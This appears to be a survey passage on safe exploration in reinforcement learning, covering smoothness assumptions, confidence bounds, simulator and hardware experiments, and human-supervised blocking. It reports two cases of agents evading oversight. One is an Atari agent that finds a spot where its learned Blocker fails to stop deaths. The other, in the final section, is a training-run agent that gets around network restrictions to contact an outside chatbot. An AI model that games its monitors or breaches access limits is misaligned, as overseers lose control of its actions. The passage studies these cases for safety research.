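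A state counts as safe if some action is certain to lead from it into the region already known to be safe. The agent can then always get back to where it started, so engineers don't need to define a safety value. If the constants are too large, the guarantee still holds but exploration is less efficient.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that, to reach this certainty, their algorithm has to explore the entire boundary of the safe region, and that the number of states on this boundary grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. They add that the algorithm would lose its deterministic guarantee if it had to handle random disturbances or learn the constants along the way.

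### Learning from analogous states

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm for finite MDPs with random transitions and known rewards, where a negative reward marks a dangerous action. The paper's motivating example is a tightrope walker who can practise on a low wire before crossing between two towers.

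The engineers supply a table of analogies. For any two state-action pairs, it matches each outcome of one with an outcome of the other and bounds the total difference between the matched probabilities. For example, one-metre jumps on ice from the 3-metre and 50-metre marks have no outcomes in common, but landing at 4 metres in the first corresponds to landing at 51 in the second. The agent can therefore learn about the second jump by practising the first.

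ASE also needs a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible outcome. If τ is 0.01, an outcome that hasn't occurred in 459 tries can be ruled out with less than a 1 percent chance of error. Without such a bound, no number of tries could rule out a rare fatal outcome. In a continuous MDP whose next state has a probability density, each individual outcome has probability zero, so no such τ exists. Roderick and colleagues leave continuous spaces to future work.

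Roderick and colleagues' theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also bounds the number of steps on which the agent does much worse than the best safe policy by a polynomial in the size of the problem. For this second guarantee, whenever the agent could safely extend its region, there must be a return path on which every unfamiliar step has a familiar analogue that matches it to within τ/4, or 0.0025 for τ = 0.01. Roderick and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are strong but argue that guaranteeing both safety and near-optimal reward requires them.

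ASE also explores more selectively than SafeMDP. It first computes the path it would take if all uncertain transitions turned out well, then tries to certify as safe only the actions on that path. SafeMDP expands the safe region in every direction, including those with little reward.

### Gaps, unknown constants and planning

Suppose the vehicle is on a track and could easily leap a ten-centimetre strip of soft ground to reach firm ground beyond it. With the Lipschitz test, it will never certify the far side. If a measurement certifies a state at some distance, every closer state passes the same test, so none of them can be soft ground, but the strip is always closer than the far side. With two coordinates, the vehicle may find a way round.

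The method of Prajapat and colleagues has the same limit for policies. Their agent can't discover a safe policy if every gradual change from its known policies to that one passes through an unsafe policy. An analogy can get an agent across a gap, because practice on one side may show that the leaps across and back are both safe. But ASE also avoids any safe region that has no safe way back, however high its rewards.

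Papers disagree about how serious a problem it is to need a bound in advance. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) says that the Lipschitz constant of a constraint is known in many cases. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that it is typically unknown, that safety depends on it, and that worst-case values are usually too large for the safe region to grow. Both can be right, because engineers can often name a constant that is certainly large enough, as with L = 12 in the table, but a useful one has to be fairly close to the true value. The agent can't safely check the constant either, because it measures only inside the certified region, and the ground may get steeper just outside.

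*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) addresses this difficulty with a version of SafeOpt that drops L and certifies settings from the Gaussian-process limits alone. The difficulty then becomes choosing the kernel and the norm bound. With the Gaussian kernel, halving the norm bound halves the permitted slope, just as halving L does, and most engineers would find a slope easier to judge than a norm.

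The theorems also assume that the agent can solve its planning problems. In SafeMDP, these are shortest-path searches on a finite map, which are fast to compute. For continuous states, ActSafe has to search over all policies and all plausible dynamics at once, and Prajapat and colleagues assume that the agent can find a solution to each of their optimization problems. If the solver misses a good plan, the agent only loses reward or stops exploring early, but if it overlooks a plausible way for the vehicle to crash, it can approve an unsafe plan. Prajapat and colleagues' implementation checks plans against a finite sample of plausible dynamics, and they rely on earlier work for the claim that this preserves the safety guarantee.

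## Experiments in simulators and on physical machines

Several algorithms in the previous section search over all policies or all plausible dynamics, which makes them impractical to run in the form their theorems cover. Researchers who test them replace these searches with samples, penalties and neural networks. A run without accidents is then direct evidence only about the simplified version.

### Small systems with probabilistic models

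Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data from Mars, using the narrow confidence limits that their theorem doesn't cover. Even if the Gaussian process describes the terrain correctly, a state that barely passes a test at 1.4 standard deviations has about an 8 percent chance of being unsafe.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with a Gaussian-process model on two standard control problems. One was a pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity, which incurred a cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6. The other was a cart with a pole hinged to it, which has four state coordinates and incurred a cost whenever the cart moved more than 0.5 from the centre. ActSafe explored for ten episodes and then used the learned model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. As and colleagues compared it with a version that relies on the model's average prediction and with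 OPAX, an exploration algorithm without safety constraints. ActSafe incurred no cost while learning, whereas both alternatives did. It also ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

Even here, the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately. The planner took the worst cost over a few sampled trajectories instead of all plausible dynamics, and it replaced the hard limit with a large penalty. The pendulum's cost budget was zero, which the theorem's Gaussian noise rules out. The comparison with the average-prediction version is still informative, because the two versions differ only in how they treat uncertainty. On these tasks, exploration was safe only when the planner took uncertainty into account.

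Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX, their algorithm for learning in one continuous run, ten times on each of three simulated machines. The pendulum had to reach a target angle near a wall without exceeding a speed limit. The car had to follow a line around an elliptical track without leaving it. The drone had to trace a heart shape in the wind while keeping its position, tilt and speed within fixed limits.

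| | Pendulum | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coordinates | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Measurements available at the start | 27 | 64 | 256 |
| Sampled dynamics per plan | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Length of a time step | 0.015 s | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |

One baseline never updated its model. Another, used for the car and the drone, explored for 1,000 or 500 steps before starting the task. Prajapat and colleagues measured regret as the distance from the path of a planner given the exact dynamics. In the car and drone experiments, they observed no constraint violations, and SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' regret. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half a time step, so the method is fast enough to control a real vehicle of this kind.

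The starting regions were easy to justify. For the drone, the safe set consisted of states close to a standstill. For the pendulum, it was a region around the hanging position in which all the sampled dynamics shared a Lyapunov function. The starting data are harder to justify for these two systems because the measurements came from a grid over the whole permitted region. Someone with a real drone would have to fly it at a wide range of speeds and tilts before safe exploration could begin. The car's measurements lay near its starting state, which is closer to what an engineer could collect safely. For the car and the drone, SageDynX also only had to learn the weights of 9 and 21 known basis functions, respectively, which is much easier than learning arbitrary smooth dynamics.

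The absence of violations is partly a result of tuning. Checking plans against a finite sample of dynamics preserves the guarantee only if the plans keep an extra margin from the limits, and the size of this margin depends on the number of samples. Prajapat and colleagues left out the margin and instead chose the number of samples so that the constraints held.

### How much a clean record excludes

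Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is above about 3/n, this chance is below 5 percent, because

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

With 95 percent confidence, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 3 percent. For ten runs, the approximate limit is 30 percent and the exact limit is 26 percent, so SageDynX's ten clean runs with the car are compatible with a method that leaves the track in one run out of four. It would take about 300 clean runs to support a guarantee with δ = 0.01, and about 30,000 to support a failure rate of one in 10,000.

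Counting steps instead of runs doesn't help. If each of ten runs had a thousand steps, 10,000 steps without a failure would seem to limit the failure rate to 0.03 percent per step, but that still allows a 26 percent chance of failure over a thousand steps. The steps of a run also aren't independent, since they share one learned model. If the model is wrong about a bend in the track, the car may go wrong there on every lap.

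The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones. Different random seeds change the noise or the initial weights of a neural network, but they don't add a wet track or a worn tyre that the simulator leaves out. Ten thousand runs without a failure would give a tight upper limit on the failure rate in that simulator, but no limit for a real car whose tyres behave differently.

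### From known states to camera images

As and colleagues also tested ActSafe on Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots drive to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The agent sees only camera images, so a small group of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process. ActSafe uses disagreement between the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty and adds it, multiplied by a tuned weight, to the predicted cost. This works poorly when all the networks make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree and the extra cost disappears.

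A network with random initial weights can't identify a safe policy, so the agent collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. According to As and colleagues, this is realistic because engineers can often supervise a machine closely at first. They also note that these steps make up less than 5 percent of the total. But someone has to keep the machine safe for those 200 episodes of a thousand steps each. The experiment therefore tests safety only after these episodes, whereas the theorem covers every episode from the first.

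The budget was 25 cost points per episode. If each unsafe step adds one point, an agent can be unsafe in 2.5 percent of its steps and still satisfy the constraint. A full training run of five million steps could then contain 125,000 unsafe steps. The budget, which As and colleagues took from earlier work on the benchmark, makes methods comparable but isn't a guide for engineers to what level of risk is acceptable. They also estimated the cost from averages over 50 episodes, so a few very bad episodes could go unnoticed.

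ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three other learning algorithms on all the main tasks, in which a simple wheeled robot was trained with ten random seeds. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the strongest of the three. With Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, ActSafe again stayed within the budget and earned somewhat less reward than LAMBDA. As and colleagues left out Doggo's box-pushing task because none of the baselines solved it.

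In a harder set of tasks, where the robot gets little or no reward until it is near its goal, ActSafe exceeded the budget once, when driving to a goal. A simulated humanoid that had to walk through a field of poles hit them or fell much less often with ActSafe than with OPAX, but it still sometimes did. This task started from a ready-made walking policy, so ActSafe only had to learn where to walk.

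In one experiment, As and colleagues replaced ActSafe's optimizer with one used in LAMBDA. The agent then exceeded the budget, although it started with the same warm-up data. The original optimizer keeps a policy within the budget by adding a penalty that rises steeply as the policy nears the limit. It formally requires unbiased estimates of costs and gradients, which As and colleagues concede they can't guarantee. Much of the safety in the image-based tasks thus depends on a component that ActSafe's theorem doesn't cover.

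The second experiment imitated a move from a simulator to a real machine. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one environment, then continued in another with a different motor gear or more floor friction. With both the original optimizer and the allowance for uncertainty, it adapted safely in five runs. Without them, it sometimes exceeded the budget. Because As and colleagues chose the changes and simulated both environments, this is weaker evidence than a test on a real robot would be.

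Safety constraints can also speed up learning. In experiments by As and colleagues on the cart-pole problem with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned to swing the pole up after a million steps of exploration. OPAX needed 1.25 million, because it spent many of them far from the centre, in places of no use for the task.

### Physical machines

Tests on physical machines have so far mostly involved simpler controllers. As and colleagues cite a racing car in 2019 and legged robots in 2023 among the systems on which methods related to SafeOpt have learned safely from little data. These methods adjust a few settings of an existing controller. A PID controller, which holds a quantity such as speed near a target, has three such settings. An engineer can often find one safe combination by hand, which serves as the starting region. As and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't scale to policies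 with more than a few parameters. ActSafe's policy for camera images has 750,000 parameters, but they tested it only in simulators.

The physical results are therefore strongest for the smallest learning problems. Safe tuning of a legged robot's controller shows that expanding a safe region can work outside a simulator, with real friction and imperfect sensors. It provides little evidence about whether a large neural network can explore safely, because such a network has no practical equivalent of the list of safe settings that protects the robot.

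As and colleagues also mention safety critics, neural networks that estimate whether an action is safe, and note that the developers of these critics have demonstrated safe policies on real hardware. It matters whether such a demonstration covers the training or only the finished policy, because a policy that never crashes may have crashed many times during training.

Physical machines also make it harder to choose the algorithm's settings. In a simulator, researchers can try several values for the uncertainty weight or the number of sampled dynamics and report results for the one that works. Crashes during these trials do no damage and usually don't appear in the results. On a physical machine, the trials would count as exploration, so they would have to be safe too. Researchers can choose the settings in a simulator beforehand, but only if it resembles the machine closely enough in the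 situations where accidents happen.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

Some early work relied on human judgement instead of a model of the risk. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning agent play three Atari video games for about four and a half hours each. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and a safe one replaced it. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

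Atari games cause no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. The agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shoot its own defences in *Space Invaders*, or die on the first level of *Road Runner*. The person overseeing the agent could prevent each of these at the last moment, and so only had to recognize immediate danger. Many real accidents, such as a car leaving the road after entering a bend too fast, become unavoidable well before they happen.

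Without supervision, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. In *Road Runner* the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent still died about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

The *Road Runner* agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second, so it was rewarded for finding deaths that the Blocker did not prevent. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The Blocker had probably been trained on few similar images and did not intervene, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training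 images, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The Blocker, unlike the agent of Plaut and colleagues, had no rule for unfamiliar states. Such a rule might have caught the corner position, but only if that position counted as unfamiliar under the rule's distance measure.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause one. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty exceeded any reward they could earn in the game. In *Pong*, this was apparently because they forgot what they had learned about the penalty. Once an agent avoided the danger zone, it no longer experienced the penalty, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When Saunders and colleagues switched off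 learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action, it took no more catastrophic actions. A penalty that makes the optimal policy safe is thus not enough if further training keeps moving the agent away from that policy.

The biggest obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as the time per observation, times the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For *Pong* this gives

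0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Training a reliable supervisor therefore takes longer when the agent is safer. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with dangerous ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that someone would have to watch the agent for at least a year. They suggested that later systems should ask for supervision only near danger or in unfamiliar places, and that an agent with a model of its world might learn to avoid catastrophes without trying them. ActSafe follows the second approach.

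### An agent that asks for rescue

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) also tried to reduce the time people spend watching. Their algorithm, PAINT, learns to detect when the agent is stuck, for example because a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. It then signals a person to reset the scene and label some of the visited states as reversible or irreversible.

Few labels are enough, because once a run reaches an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. The person can therefore find the first irreversible state by repeatedly labeling the middle state of the remaining stretch. For a run of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 labels instead of 100,000.

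Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks with five runs each. In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, whereas two earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state. With a robot arm, it needed 80 resets for moving a mug and 124 for inserting a peg, far fewer than other methods that request resets. With a running robot that could flip onto its back, it needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a method that received a label at every step.

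In the maze, PAINT labelled almost everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including many places from which the agent could have returned. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through such errors, but it depends on the largest error in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error close to 1 allows a loss of about 20,000, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore useless here, but the agent still learned the task because the mislabelled places weren't on its path to the goal.

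But PAINT doesn't prevent permanent mistakes on its own, because it learns about irreversible states by entering them. In the maze, the agent even moved at random for the rest of an episode after concluding that it was stuck, to collect more examples, which helped it learn faster. This strategy is reasonable if the worst outcome is a mug on the floor and someone can pick it up, but a vehicle that drove off a cliff would have to be replaced. PAINT does require far less of its helper than the agent of Plaut and colleagues requires of its mentor, because the helper only has to say whether the agent is stuck and put it back. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

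## Evidence on whether the smoothness assumptions hold

A safe-exploration theorem applies to the survey vehicle only if its premises hold for the actual ground. One such premise is that the safety value changes by at most 2 tonnes per metre. Researchers have tested some of these premises, and several fail in common settings.

### What data can show about a Lipschitz constant

Measurements can refute a Lipschitz bound. Suppose two measurements taken 10 centimetres apart differ by 0.5 tonnes, and each has an error of at most 0.1 tonnes. The true values then differ by at least 0.3 tonnes, so the safety value changes by an average of at least 3 tonnes per metre between the two points, and a bound of L = 2 tonnes per metre is too low.

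No finite number of measurements can confirm a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose engineers measure the safety value every 10 centimetres and get exactly 1 tonne each time. These results fit L = 0, but they also fit a pothole five centimetres wide between two measuring points, where the value falls to −1 tonne at a slope of 80 tonnes per metre. A finer grid would rule out only wider potholes. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

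Statisticians can bound a function's Lipschitz constant from below but not from above, as Keslin explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026). For each candidate constant, Keslin's method finds the function with that constant that best fits the noisy measurements, and rejects the constant if even this function misses them by more than noise would explain. The smallest constant not rejected is the lower bound. As randomly placed measurements accumulate, the method eventually rejects every constant that is too low, but an engineer can't tell when that has happened. Keslin suggests lowering the confidence level, which makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true constant but doesn't guarantee that it will.

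*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the fact that (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that less than a fraction ε of the sampling distribution is steeper than the estimate. For ε = 0.1 percent and δ = 1 percent, that is about 4,600 samples. The paper concludes that the estimate will be close to the true Lipschitz constant, but this bound alone doesn't limit how steep the remaining 0.1 percent can be, so the samples could still miss a sharp change in a narrow region. The result also covers only places that the sampling reaches, which for a safe explorer are the places it has already certified as safe.

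*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating a Lipschitz constant from random measurements gets harder with more coordinates. Suppose the steep part of a function spans a tenth of the range of each coordinate. With one coordinate, 29 random measurements have a 95 percent chance of hitting the steep part. With six, it takes about three million, and a single hit isn't enough to determine the slope. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses how many random samples it takes to overestimate the constant, and its worst case is a function that reaches its steepest slope at only one point.

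### Norm bounds and confidence limits

Algorithms that use Gaussian processes usually also need a bound on the RKHS norm, which is even harder to obtain. The smoothest function that passes through a set of exact measurements never has a larger norm than the true function, so finite data generally yield only an underestimate, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes. That paper tries to infer the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable upper bound from what they usually know about a machine. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the theoretical confidence limits with a rule of thumb, usually two standard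 deviations.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measures how often this rule of thumb fails. The experiment used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each function, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. On average, the function went outside the two-standard-deviation limits somewhere in 27 percent of cases. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, because some functions went outside the limits almost every time and others almost never. According to the paper's description, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which it checked the limits, so part of the 27 percent may come from extrapolation.

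The experimenters then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function. With limits at two standard deviations, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With the theoretical limits, no runs did when the assumed norm was the true value of 10, but 1,338 did when it was 2.5, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100.

They repeated the comparison on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each:

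| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

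The guarantee with δ = 0.01 is supposed to hold for each function separately. In the second row, it failed in more than 13 percent of runs on the worst function, even though the overall violation rate of 0.86 percent was below δ. A very cautious norm bound isn't a good solution either, because when the bound was twice the true norm, two runs in three never got beyond their starting point.

LoSBO, the paper's own algorithm, applies the same Lipschitz test as SafeOpt, but its lower limit is the measurement minus the largest possible error E, so its safety doesn't depend on a norm bound. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but can't make it unsafe. The guarantee holds with certainty if L and E are correct. In the experiments, however, L was set to the true function's steepest slope on a fine grid plus 10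 percent, which nobody can calculate for an unknown machine. The zeros in the last row therefore confirm the proof, but they aren't evidence that engineers can find a suitable L. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the result is reliable.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the norm but estimates it during the search. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, sorts them by norm, and picks a value near the top of the list. By the paper's formula, 130 random functions are enough for 99 percent confidence that the chosen value exceeds the true norm with probability at least 95 percent. Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, and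 report better safety than existing methods.

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. This replaces one premise that is hard to check with another. Engineers choose the distribution of the random functions, and nothing guarantees that the norm of the true function, which might describe the ground under a vehicle, follows the resulting distribution of norms.

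Tokmak and colleagues don't consider it restrictive to assume that the true function has some finite norm, because functions from a suitable kernel can approximate any continuous function. But if the true function has no finite norm, the norms of the approximations grow without limit as the approximations improve. For example, a safety value that drops abruptly at a sheer edge has no finite norm. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a bounded norm for the function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and acknowledges that if the kernel can't represent this function, the guarantee holds only for the best approximation. An engineer would then also need to know how far the approximation is from the real boundary.

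### Contact and impact

Robots that walk or handle objects constantly make and break contact, which can change their motion abruptly. A vehicle that clips a post may spin round, even if a path one millimetre to the side would have cleared it. Many simulators soften contact by treating hard surfaces as if they gave way slightly. According to *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* (2024), the robotics benchmarks most used in reinforcement learning run on MuJoCo, a simulator that relaxes contact in this way. Results on these benchmarks are therefore based on smoother dynamics than those of real robots, and so is any Lipschitz constant derived from such a simulator.

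A differentiable simulator calculates how the outcome of a run would change if the policy changed slightly, by multiplying the sensitivities of successive steps. A learner can use this gradient to improve the policy with fewer runs than it would need with rewards alone. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) explains that this advantage lasts only while the simulated dynamics are smooth. As the simulated surfaces approach the stiffness of real ones, the gradients vary more and more between runs that include contact.

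*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh et al., 2022) concludes that these gradients can make learning worse if the dynamics are stiff, chaotic or nearly discontinuous, and that the error may not show up as variance. For example, suppose the vehicle aims to stop 20 centimetres from the cliff edge, and the wind shifts it by up to half a metre either way, with all shifts equally likely. It falls in 30 percent of runs, and aiming one centimetre closer raises this to 31 percent. In any single run, however, a tiny change of aim almost never changes whether the vehicle falls. The simulator therefore calculates a gradient of zero in every run, so the estimate is wrong even though it has no variance.

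Softening the edge doesn't help much. If the simulator replaces it with a steep slope one millimetre wide, only one run in a thousand ends on the slope. A batch of a hundred runs misses the slope about 90 percent of the time, and the gradient estimate is again zero. If one run hits it, the estimate is ten times the true gradient. The wind makes the average outcome a smooth function of the aim, but a learner that relies on the gradients of single runs doesn't benefit from this.

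Learning can still succeed under these conditions. Training with the stiff simulator in *End-to-End and Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics* took fewer samples than PPO, a standard method that uses no simulator gradients, although the simulator's gradients could become unstable. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk plausibly with smoothed contact. These results show that a useful policy doesn't require Lipschitz dynamics, but not how far that policy is from the optimum or how often the robot would fall on hard ground.

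### Chaotic dynamics

Neighbouring trajectories can also separate without any impact. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* proves that if they separate faster than discounting shrinks the weight of future costs, a policy's total cost may not be Lipschitz in the policy's parameters either. The paper tests for this on three simulated machines. The experimenters gave a small neural network random weights, perturbed the weights by random amounts of typical size σ, and recorded how much the total cost varied. If the cost is Lipschitz, its variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of variance against σ on logarithmic scales has a slope of 2 or more.

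For an inverted pendulum with γ = 0.9, the slope was 1.98, which is consistent with a Lipschitz function. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, the estimated Hölder exponent was 0.43, so making a perturbation a hundred times smaller reduces the change in cost only about sevenfold. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the slope was also far below 2. Its cost curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ = 0.99, which the paper calls the most common discount factor.

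These measurements can't show that the total cost is truly fractal. The experiments summed costs over only 1,000 steps, and the paper notes that the total cost is smooth when the dynamics are smooth and the horizon is finite. The experiments do show extreme roughness at the scales tested, down to steps of 10⁻⁷ for the acrobot. The distinction makes little difference to an engineer, because a finite but enormous Lipschitz constant is no more useful than none.

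It matters more that the weights were random. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined the landscape around solutions found by an optimizer, for the hopper and other machines, with episodes of 1 to 20 seconds. When the solution was a fixed sequence of motor torques, longer episodes made the landscape noisier and added false peaks. When the solution was a policy that reacts to the state, the peaks were almost round, probably because a good policy corrects small deviations before they grow, which a fixed sequence can't do. Such plots may also miss very fine roughness, so the two papers don't necessarily contradict each other.

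If this explanation is right, smoothness depends on the policy as well as on the machine. A smoothness assumption may then hold near a well-trained policy but fail for the untrained policies an agent tries first, when safe exploration most relies on it.

The way a policy issues its commands also affects smoothness. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) put a low-level controller between the policy and the simulated body. This made the landscape clearly smoother for fixed sequences of actions, but only slightly so for learned policies.

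### Which situations count as close

Distance in metres is an obvious measure of similarity between positions on a track, but the obvious measure for camera images, Euclidean distance between pixel values, can rate a dangerous change as smaller than a harmless one. In an image of 200 by 200 pixels with three colour values each, all between 0 and 1, a passing cloud that darkens every value by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 35. A crack in the ground that changes a hundred pixels by 0.5 moves it by less than 9. An agent that uses this distance and treats the cloudy image as familiar will treat the crack as familiar too. Text has the same problem, since "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" differ by one short word.

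Engineers therefore usually use a neural network to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a learned representation, and compare those lists instead. As with the spots on the X-ray, Plaut and colleagues' agent is then safe only if the representation places dangerous images away from safe ones.

Adversarial examples show that trained networks can be far from smooth. Christian Szegedy and co-authors reported in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. These changes don't alter the object in the picture or any real danger, so the steepness is in the network rather than in the world. This matters for safe exploration because someone could use such a change to make a network map a dangerous state close to a safe one. Adversarial examples alone don't show how often this happens by accident.

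However, an agent can find a learned model's errors during training even without an attacker, as the *Road Runner* agent did when it found the corner that the Blocker missed. A representation that works on randomly chosen test images may therefore still fail on the states that a reward-seeking agent reaches.

Engineers can test a representation by searching for pairs of states that are close together but differ in risk. This search has the same limit as one for a Lipschitz constant. Engineers also need to know the true risk in each state, which they can learn only from an accident, an expert or a trustworthy model.

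### Agents that act on real computers

Resetting an episode doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, which restarting the run can't take back. OpenAI's safety case had relied on blocked internet access and on monitoring. The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It has since added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, even though the reward signal already penalized the behaviour. None of the smoothness tests described above involved an agent of this kind.
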